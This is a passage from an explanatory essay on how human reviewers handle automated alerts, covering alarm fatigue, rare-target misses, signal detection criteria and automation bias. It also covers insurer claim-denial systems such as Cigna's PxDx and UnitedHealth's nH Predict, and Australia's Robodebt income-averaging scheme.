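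Regulators can weaken this incentive by requiring the tests. The OCC's 2024 order told Bank of America to document how it sets its thresholds, test them periodically and have someone independent validate them. The bank must give its board regular reports on any backlog. It must also report in writing each case where a faulty threshold kept potentially suspicious activity from further review, so the directors should learn of suppressed alerts as well as unread ones.

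## What many false alarms do to reviewers

Even a bank that suppresses no alerts and opens every one can miss a launderer, because the reviewer may look at her file and close it. False alarms make this more likely. At the camera shop, 920 of the month's 1,000 alerts are harmless, so an employee who closed them all unread would be right 92 percent of the time.

Alarm fatigue means responding to alarms more slowly, less often or less carefully after many false ones. People often blame it for reviewers' mistakes, but a reviewer can also overlook a fraud because frauds are rare, accept a wrong suggestion from the software, or get tired. These problems need different remedies. A reviewer who has learned to distrust alerts dismisses too many, while one who defers to the software may confirm too many.

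### Answering fewer alarms

In the laboratory, most people answer alarms about as often as they expect them to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found this in about 90 percent of participants, while the other 10 percent answered either all of the alarms or none. People also tend to answer more slowly when most warnings are false, an effect that *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) studied.

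At the shop's precision of 8 percent, matching would mean checking about one alert in 12. This is a poor policy if the alerts all look alike. In the earlier notation, checking every alert is worth p × L − c per alert, and checking a random share p of them is worth p times as much. If every held order is for a £900 camera and a check costs £3, checking them all is worth £69 per alert and matching is worth £5.52. Matching makes more sense for people who can pick out the alerts that are more likely to be correct, or who have other urgent work.

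Responding to alarms takes up 35 percent of an intensive-care nurse's working time, according to the systematic review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, which leaves less time for other urgent work. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm for 461 patients at a San Francisco hospital over 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million alarms, including 381,560 audible ones, or 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Nurse researchers checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8 percent of them false. Even brushing one's teeth could set off an alarm. Many true alarms were also of little use. Of 168 real episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous rhythm, 93 percent were too short to need treatment.

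Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. To link alarms to harm, they cite a 2010 death in which a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest and nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

An alert in an office queue usually stays there until somebody closes it, so a bank analyst can't ignore it the way a nurse can ignore a beep. But she can type "consistent with customer profile" and move on, and the bank will count the alert as reviewed. If she is matching her effort to how often the alerts are right, the only sign may be a large number of very short reviews.

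### Missing what is rare

People are also more likely to miss things they are looking for when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, varied how often the target appeared in an artificial search task. Volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

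Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1 percent of the mammograms showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12 percent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study, which complicates the comparison, but Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything, because no patient depended on the answer.

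Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained screeners miss rare targets too. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no such effect, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

An exception queue should reduce this problem, because the flagging rule removes most of the harmless cases. In the camera shop, the rule raises the share of frauds among the orders a reviewer sees from 0.1 percent to 8 percent. But some types of fraud can still be rare in the queue. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. Players found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association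 for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who sees stolen cards every day might likewise overlook the one order a year that involves a corrupt warehouse employee.

All these people were searching pictures. A fraud reviewer reads text and numbers and can call the customer, so the percentages may not apply to fraud review.

### When dismissing alerts is rational

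Signal detection theory distinguishes a person's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell bad cases from harmless ones, from her criterion, which is how much evidence she requires before she calls a case bad. A count of her mistakes doesn't separate the two.

Suppose every held order leaves the reviewer with an impression of how suspicious it is. For honest orders, the impressions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For frauds, they follow a curve of the same width around a higher average, d′, which measures her sensitivity. She cancels an order if her impression exceeds her criterion, k. If p is the share of frauds among the alerts, L the cost of approving a fraud and G the cost of refusing an honest buyer, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

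k = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p) × G) / (p × L)]

A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who always uses the best criterion would make these mistakes:

| Frauds among alerts | L compared with G | Best criterion | Frauds approved | Honest orders refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 8% | Equal | 2.2 | 59% | 1.3% |
| 8% | 15 times as high | 0.9 | 13% | 19% |

In the second row, the reviewer dismisses about 955 of the shop's 1,000 alerts, including 47 of the 80 frauds. She is just as skilled and attentive as in the first row, and she makes 59 mistakes. With the first row's criterion she would have made 159, most of them refusals of honest buyers. So a manager who sees a reviewer dismiss 95 percent of her alerts can't conclude that she has stopped trying.

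A wrongly approved camera order costs the shop £900 and a lost customer costs it £60, so the criterion in the last row suits it best. But if customers complain to the reviewer about canceled orders and nobody tells her about the frauds, she will behave as though the two mistakes cost about the same. Her behavior is rational given what she experiences, but it's bad for the shop.

Experiments mostly support the idea that rarity changes the criterion and not the sensitivity. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criteria became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect. The difference in sensitivity was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Smaller studies found larger shifts in the criterion, so publication bias may have inflated the 1.8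 average. Fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

The mammography results fit a little less well. The published error rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the radiologists' sensitivity may also have been lower in the clinic. With only 50 cancers, this difference could easily be due to chance.

A recent experiment challenges the standard account more directly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each do 1,420 searches for a T among L's, and after a quarter of the searches asked whether they had been thinking about something else. Targets appeared in 10 percent of the searches for some participants and 50 percent for others. In most of the analyses, mind wandering explained most of the extra misses in the 10 percent group. If that is right, a reviewer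 who sees one harmless alert after another misses the fraud because her attention has drifted, not because she has sensibly raised her standard of proof.

The two findings may be compatible. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifts less when people aren't told after each search whether they were right, and Dewis and colleagues gave participants no such feedback. Their experiment may therefore have weakened the criterion shift, which is the usual cause, and allowed mind wandering to play a larger part. It also relied on participants' own reports of their thoughts, and researchers can't randomly assign mind wandering.

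Many reviewers get no feedback on their decisions. A bank analyst rarely learns whether a customer she cleared was a launderer, so laboratory experiments, which usually give feedback, probably overstate how far her criterion moves. The criterion could even move the other way. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items along a continuous scale without feedback. As clear examples of a category became rarer, people began to include milder ones. A moderator who sees fewer and fewer real threats might similarly start to treat rude posts as threatening.

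### Deferring to the software

Reviewers often see a score or a recommendation along with the case. Automation bias is the tendency to follow such advice despite available evidence against it.

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began to show its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. Staff used the score, the call and the family's records to decide whether to send an investigator. The highest-risk cases were labeled "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. A software fault gave the model some wrong inputs, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score.

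*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the correct ones. Staff investigated 66 percent of all cases with the mandatory label, but only 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. The county then provided services to more than half of the investigated families in the first group and 15 percent of those in the second, which suggests that staff had noticed something real.

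This is good evidence that experienced people can overrule a faulty score, though most of the errors were small. Even with the nine-point drop, staff still investigated more than half of the wrongly labeled cases. Some of those investigations were probably justified, because "wrong" here means that the score differed from the model's intended output, and the intended output can also be wrong about a family.

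*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse when they were given wrong suggestions. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

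The hotline staff had several advantages over the radiologists. They had heard the call, could look up the correct records, and had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. The radiologists were judging the same image as the supposed AI system, so they had less to check its suggestion against. The experimenters had also used ten cases to teach them to trust it.

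The shop's reviewer can judge an order better if she can phone the customer than if she has only the software's summary. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies that link time pressure and complex tasks to overreliance on software, so a bank that responds to a backlog by demanding faster reviews may also make its reviewers more likely to defer to the software.

In a queue where 92 percent of alerts are false, few reviewers will keep believing that an alert means fraud. Deferring to the system is more dangerous when the screen also recommends "close", because that recommendation will nearly always be right and reviewers will have little reason to check it when it is wrong.

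### Tiring over a shift

Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies to people watching a display on which very little happens. A reviewer who opens a new case every three minutes is much busier, so we can't assume that her judgment also fails after half an hour. The mind-wandering experiment suggests a different danger, a long run of harmless cases. At a precision of 1 percent, a reviewer who reads 50 alerts a day will see no fraud on about three days in five.

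An organization can look for fatigue in its own records, but a chart of decisions by hour may be misleading. Suppose the shop's reviewer cancels 10 percent of held orders in the morning and 6 percent in the afternoon. She may be tired, or the queue may show her the highest-scoring orders first, so that fewer of the afternoon's orders are frauds and she should cancel fewer. To separate the two explanations, the shop would have to spread orders randomly across the day for a few weeks and compare how many frauds she approved in each hour.

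### Whether false alarms or misses do more harm

Designers of safety-critical alarms usually prefer a low threshold, because a false alarm seems less harmful than a missed emergency. Some researchers object that people stop responding properly to an alarm that is usually false.

Misses also affect control room operators. If an alarm sometimes fails to sound, they have to keep checking the instruments themselves, which takes attention away from other work. Reviewers working from an exception queue can't compensate this way because they never see the unflagged cases. When the rule misses a fraud, it goes undetected and the reviewers' behavior doesn't change. False alarms do change how they treat the alerts they see, so the threshold affects detection both by determining which cases are flagged and by influencing how reviewers handle them.

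The table below shows how much this can matter for the invented card issuer from earlier, whose alerts have a precision of 4.3 percent at the lower threshold and 13.1 percent at the higher one. The second row takes reviewers' miss rates from Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers, with estimates for the points in between. The third assumes that reviewers have a d′ of 2 and treat both kinds of mistake as equally serious.

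| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 900 | 750 |
| Found, with the volunteers' miss rates | about 710 | about 640 |
| Found, with equal costs and a d′ of 2 | about 260 | about 390 |

With the volunteers' miss rates, the lower threshold finds about 70 more frauds instead of 150, so the £45,405 of extra reviewing costs about £650 per additional fraud instead of £303. In the last row, the issuer reads 15,135 more alerts and finds less fraud. Neither row is a forecast for a real bank, but an issuer testing a new threshold should count the frauds its reviewers catch, not just the ones its software flags.

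### What the remedies do

Training can help if it teaches reviewers to recognize something they used to overlook. Suppose a course raises the shop reviewer's d′ from 2 to 3, which would be an unusually large gain. With equal costs and 8 percent precision, she would approve 25 percent of the frauds instead of 59 percent. The same trained reviewer would approve only 7 percent if half the alerts were frauds, so training doesn't remove the effect of a low base rate. Without any training, a better flagging rule that raised precision to 30 percent would reduce her misses to 28 percent. A course that only tells her to be more vigilant would probably just loosen her criterion, so she would refuse more honest buyers as well as more fraudulent ones.

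Most attempts to make people better at finding rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including searching in pairs and forcing people to slow down. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if people had become more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from non-targets. Planted test cases work on a similar principle, but according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* they did no better than having two people read each mammogram.

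False feedback can also shift the criterion. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that both false feedback and motivation help. In a mammography experiment by Kunar and colleagues, described by Caruso and colleagues, summaries that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report cancer. To use false feedback, an employer would have to keep lying to its staff, and it could get a similar effect honestly by telling them what a missed fraud costs. Unequal rewards also improved detection of rare targets in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), but rarity still had a stronger influence than reward.

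Vendors often offer explanations to protect against automation bias. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) describes a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) warns that explanations can sometimes even increase trust in wrong advice. A reason such as "card and delivery address are in different countries" may still save the reviewer time by telling her where to look, but it doesn't give her an independent way to check whether the software is right.

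Some evidence from hospitals supports reducing false alarms at the source. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) cites a study by Bi and colleagues in which alarm fatigue fell after nurses learned to manage alarms and adjust them to each patient. The adjustments also reduced false alarms, so it's hard to say how much of the benefit came from the lessons. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors prompt nurses to make such adjustments, and that hospitals be able to set a short delay before some alarms sound. A bank could do something similar by segmenting its customers, as in the example of cafés and households.

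Rotating reviewers between queues is easy to arrange, and the mind-wandering result is a reason to try it. But a new queue with equally few frauds might relieve boredom only briefly, and a reviewer who moves often has less time to learn what an ordinary café's accounts look like.

Ranking alerts by score looks more promising, at least in theory. Suppose the shop puts its 200 highest-scoring alerts first, and 60 of its 80 flagged frauds are among them. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and equal costs for both kinds of error would find 33 frauds in the unsorted queue. If she adjusts her criterion to the part of the sorted list she is reading, she finds about 47 and refuses almost no additional honest buyers. All of the gain comes from the first 200 alerts, where she finds about 43 frauds instead of 25. In the other 800 she approves about four frauds out of five, which is more than before, so the time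 she spends on them might be better spent on longer checks of the first 200.

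## Insurance claims signed off in batches

A health insurance reviewer who signs off on a claim without reading it can leave a patient with a bill, because the software has already queued the claim for denial and the signature completes the denial. When a bank analyst closes an alert without reading it, by contrast, the customer usually never finds out.

Most claims never reach a reviewer. Software checks the treatment and diagnosis codes against the insurer's coverage rules, pays the claims that fit, and rejects some for administrative reasons, such as a lapsed policy. But many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A nurse typically screens the claim first. Regulators told ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, that the doctor should examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use medical expertise to decide.

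### Why Cigna built PxDx

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, had drawn up a list of the conditions that justified certain tests and treatments, called PxDx for "procedure to diagnosis". If a claim didn't match the list, software sent it to a medical director for denial. Former employees said that these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files.

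The reason was cost. Former executives said denying a claim in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small claims. This made sense under the rule given earlier for when a review is worthwhile. If a review costs $300, an insurer that counts only its own money should never review a $200 claim, even if it is certain the claim is bad.

With batch signing, a denial cost almost nothing. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. Reviewing each claim individually would have cost a few hundred dollars, more than the denial saved. Cigna added the test despite a warning in its own presentation of "a negative customer experience".

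### What 1.2 seconds measures

ProPublica reported that over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica's follow-up gave the source as internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked. Neither article explains how the average was calculated, so it's unclear what the 1.2 seconds included.

If the average is right, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken her about 40 hours, or one working week. If each claim had received ten minutes (a modest assumption), Cigna would have needed about 156 doctors working full time for the two months.

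An average over a batch can't show how long a doctor spent on each claim. Becker's reports in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* that Cigna sends its doctors no more than 50 mismatched claims at a time. At an average of 1.2 seconds each, a batch of 50 takes one minute. A doctor could spend that minute on two odd-looking claims and ignore the other 48, or glance down the whole list. One former Cigna doctor described a faster pace, about ten seconds for 50 claims.

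Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate but offers no other figure in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions. In the filing, Cigna says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", but it does not list the patient's medical record.

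This omission may matter more than the speed. These doctors apparently had little to go on beyond the codes that the software had already compared, so spending five minutes on each claim would have given them little new information.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. He appealed, and another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

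### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna describes PxDx as simple code matching for about 50 low-cost services. It says the software automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1 percent of all the company's claims. Doctors who used the wrong code can resubmit the claim, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill patients for a denied service. Cigna also stresses that the review takes place after the patient has been treated.

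These points limit the harm a wrong denial can do, but they don't show how many denials were wrong. If the doctors denied all of the remaining 6 percent, the 300,000 denials would have come from about five million claims, most of which the software paid promptly. A former executive told ProPublica that Cigna had been paying all these claims before PxDx, so the 94 percent of claims it paid are hard to count as a benefit of the system.

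Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In its answer to their complaint, Cigna (2025) admits that it has used PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The patients' plans promised that a medical director would make such decisions. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because its doctors used the software.

Judge Dale Drozd rejected that interpretation in March 2025. He wrote that the plan did not allow an algorithm to decide even if "a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). At that stage, he was deciding only whether the plaintiffs had a plausible legal claim, not whether Cigna's doctors had signed without reading. He let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continue, but dismissed the claim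 for unpaid benefits. He also removed three of the six plaintiffs after a Cigna medical officer swore that their claims had never gone through PxDx, Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked the judge to give the plaintiffs until October 29 to file their case for a class action. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut. The spreadsheets and the doctors' testimony could eventually show what the 1.2 seconds measured.

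Doctors can also be rushed when they review claims one at a time. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Debby Day, a medical director who decided on requests for critical care, said her bosses warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk being fired. This is one doctor's account, but it suggests that ending batch approval would not be enough to ensure careful review if managers still rewarded speed.

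### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

PxDx checks a bill after treatment. nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving the hospital. The dispute over it concerns patients with Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the federal insurance program for older and disabled Americans. These patients are still in the facility, so a denial can end their care unless they pay for it themselves.

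The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict's estimates in place of doctors' judgment, and that managers expected staff to keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the allegation is true, a care coordinator who thought a patient needed three more days could hardly have acted on that judgment without missing her target. UnitedHealth says that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions, and that the lawsuit therefore rests on a "faulty premise".

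No court has settled this question. A magistrate judge said in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) that it was an argument for later in the case. The surviving claims are about contracts. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the plaintiffs say the company broke that promise.

The same order cites an October 2024 report by the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee. According to the judge's summary, UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth adopted the company's services and its tool together, so comparing the rates before and after can't separate their effects. Such care can take place in rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where naviHealth has sworn it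 doesn't use the tool. The increase also doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong.

The judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its developers designed it to replace doctors, and how the company's AI review board oversaw it. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The order also covers care coordinators' performance evaluations, pay records and disciplinary records, which will probably be more useful for the allegation about staff. A bonus for matching the software's estimate would give a coordinator a reason to follow it against her own judgment, however the software was designed.

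In September 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The company wanted to add a "filed-rate" defense, which generally limits courts' power to second-guess prices that a regulator has approved.

### Why reversals on appeal are not an error rate

The UnitedHealth plaintiffs also alleged that nH Predict had a 90 percent error rate, because patients who appealed won more than nine times in ten. That calculation leaves out everyone who did not appeal.

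Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal, v the share of those appeals that succeed, and u the share of the other denials that would have been reversed on appeal. The share of all denials that an appeal would reverse is then

a × v + (1 − a) × u

Insurers can count appeals and reversals, but nobody observes how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. In a 2023 letter that ProPublica describes, the chair of a House committee wrote that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five denials of advance approval for medical procedures, and that about 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. At those rates, members appeal 20 of every 100 denials and win 16 reversals. The other 80 denials might all have been right or all wrong, so the overall share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 16 to 96 percent.

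For PxDx the range would be wider still, because Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. If 80 percent of those appeals succeeded, the overall share could be anywhere from 4 to 99 percent. The 80 percent is an assumption, since the House figures concern a different kind of denial.

People who appeal probably have stronger cases on average. Their doctors may have told them the insurer was wrong, or the bill may be large enough to justify the trouble. That would make u lower than v. But some patients with good cases are too ill to appeal, or would rather pay $200 than spend months arguing. Howrigon, the former executive who questioned PxDx's purpose, told ProPublica that an insurer might find it economical to deny every claim and see which ones came back.

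A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless, because the patient's doctor may have since sent a missing test result or corrected a code. Failed appeals can also mislead. Van Terheyden's first appeal failed, which would have counted as evidence that Cigna was right. To estimate the error rate, an insurer could have outside doctors review the full medical records for a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed.

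### Flagged car claims

Insurers face a similar problem when they measure their success at finding fraud. Suppose a driver reports a collision three weeks after buying a policy, there is no police report, and the repair shop has appeared in several suspicious claims. The insurer's software flags the claim, and a claims handler calls the driver. If the driver's answers are inconsistent, the handler refers the claim to a fraud investigator, who can inspect the car, compare the damage with the driver's account and interview the other driver. Unlike Cigna's medical directors, the investigator collects evidence that the software didn't have.

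In a hypothetical year, an insurer receives 10,000 claims and flags 800. Handlers clear 600 of these and refer 200, and investigators confirm fraud in 60. The referral rate is 25 percent of flagged claims, or 2 percent of all claims, and the confirmation rate is 30 percent of referrals.

Suppose a manager wants a higher confirmation rate, so handlers refer only the 50 most obvious cases and investigators confirm 35. The rate rises to 70 percent, but the insurer catches 25 fewer frauds. The rate also depends on what counts as "confirmed." If 20 of the original 60 claimants withdrew when the investigator asked for more documents, some of them may have been honest people who gave up. Without those 20, the original confirmation rate falls from 30 to 20 percent.

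### Would the new laws stop a one-second signature?

Some older rules seem to forbid signing off on claims without reviewing them. California's insurance regulations require a "thorough, fair and objective investigation", and Maryland officials told ProPublica that a doctor who rubber-stamped the software's output would have trouble complying with state law. Neither rule, as ProPublica describes it, sets a minimum review time or lists the records a reviewer must open.

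California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more specific. Only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician may decide that care is not medically necessary, and that person must consider the patient's clinical history and circumstances and the treating doctor's recommendation. The law covers reviews before and after treatment and applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so Cigna's objection to the word "algorithm" would not help it much under this law. A doctor who sees only two codes could hardly comply. But the law sets no minimum time, so a doctor who opened each record for a moment could still claim to have considered it.

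Arizona's HB 2175, passed in 2025 and in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, use independent judgment and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. This should prevent a doctor from denying 50 claims with one signature. The law would be harder to enforce against a doctor who clicked through 50 denials one at a time without reviewing them, unless the insurer's records showed what she had opened and for how long.

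Texas's SB 815, also from 2025, bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. That could prohibit software from recommending a denial, which would go further than a rule about signatures. An insurer might reply that its software only sorts claims and the doctor makes the whole decision, which is close to what Cigna and UnitedHealth already argue.

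State laws of this kind generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them, because federal law takes precedence. Those workers rely largely on the terms of their plan documents. Part of the Cigna lawsuit is continuing because the plan terms promised a decision by a medical director, but an employer and its insurer could leave that promise out of future plans.

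## Benefit-fraud systems in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands

A benefit agency that makes a mistake can demand back a year or more of payments that the recipient has already spent, and can deduct the money from later payments or a tax refund. During the 2010s, agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands wrongly made such demands of many thousands of people, partly because software had picked them out. Australia had removed most of its reviewers from the process, Michigan let a computer make fraud findings alone, and Dutch staff worked on files that a model had selected partly by nationality. Alarm fatigue had little to do with these errors.

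### Robodebt and income averaging

Australia pays income support every two weeks, and by law the amount depends on what the recipient earned in those two weeks. But the tax office mostly has wage figures for longer periods, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, had for years compared the two sets of records. In 2015 it began to calculate debts directly from them, under a program the public called Robodebt.

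The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the calculation. Software took a person's annual employment income from tax records, divided it evenly among the year's fortnights, and compared each share with what she had declared for that fortnight. If the share was higher, the department asked her to prove she had not under-reported her income, and demanded repayment if she couldn't.

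Suppose a casual worker packs fruit for half the year and can't find work for the other half. She claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight while she is out of work, and the rules reduce it by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150. (These figures and rules are invented, and simpler than the real ones.)

| | Packing season | Out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnights | 13 | 13 |
| Actual pay per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
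| Averaged pay per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | Did not claim | $500 |
| Benefit due on her actual pay | Did not claim | $500 |
| Benefit due on her averaged pay | Did not claim | $75 |

The software flags her because the tax records show $26,000 and she declared nothing while on benefits. It then counts her as earning $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work and calculates a debt of 13 × $425, or $5,525, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing. The department could add a 10 percent penalty, which it called a "recovery fee", bringing the demand to about $6,078.

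If the packing shed had given the exact dates of her job, the software would have spread her pay over those 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the tax year. If somebody claims benefits only in months when she earns little, averaging over the year can only raise her apparent income in those months, so any resulting error is to her disadvantage. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission on the scheme wrote at Austaxpolicy, a tax-policy blog, that averaging was particularly unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

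### How the checking moved to the recipient

*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), on the law blog barnoldlaw, reprints the overview from the commission's final report. The commission found that before Robodebt, a mismatch was only a reason to look at a file. Each year the department picked about 20,000 files with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the recipient's employers to provide more specific pay records. In the fruit packer's case, one inquiry to the packing shed would have been enough.

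Under Robodebt, the department planned to act on 866,857 mismatches from three tax years, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace. It expected gross savings of $1.1 billion, or about $1,270 per case, which it could achieve only if most cases needed no staff time. The estimate was doubtful because, as the commission pointed out, a mismatch isn't necessarily an overpayment, and the files already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money.

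Cigna made small denials worthwhile by reducing the doctor's review to a signature. The Australian department got a similar saving by giving the reviewer's work to recipients, who had to find payslips up to five years old. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had gone out of business. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

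On the ten-level scale of automation, this is close to level 6, at which the software acts unless somebody vetoes it in time. Here the person accused held the veto but might not know it, because the department often wrote to an old address. In trials in 2015, only about 40 percent of people made contact. Others logged on and confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, and nobody warned them that the department would then average it. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those in the online program.

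In September 2016 the department expanded from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its staff had once reviewed in a year. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during this phase. The notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt, so even a determined recipient would have had trouble finding the mistake.

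### Three years of objections

The errors came to light almost at once. By December 2016 the press was widely reporting on people with plainly wrong debts, many of whom had first heard of the debt from a debt collector. The main association of welfare charities wrote to the minister that month, explaining that averaging was producing the errors.

In 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which made welfare policy, had already advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to the Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

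The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017. The policy department gave him a new in-house opinion that averaging was permissible as a last resort. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion with the untrue explanation that the scheme had changed since then. In April he reported that the system produced accurate debts based on the available information. The fruit packer's debt was accurate in this sense, because the software calculated it correctly from information that didn't show when she had worked. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

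Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department followed each ruling in that case but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. In the camera shop, an appeal also corrects one canceled order and leaves the threshold alone, which is reasonable if the order was an unlucky exception. The tribunal, however, had found a fault in the averaging rule itself, and correcting individual cases did not fix it.

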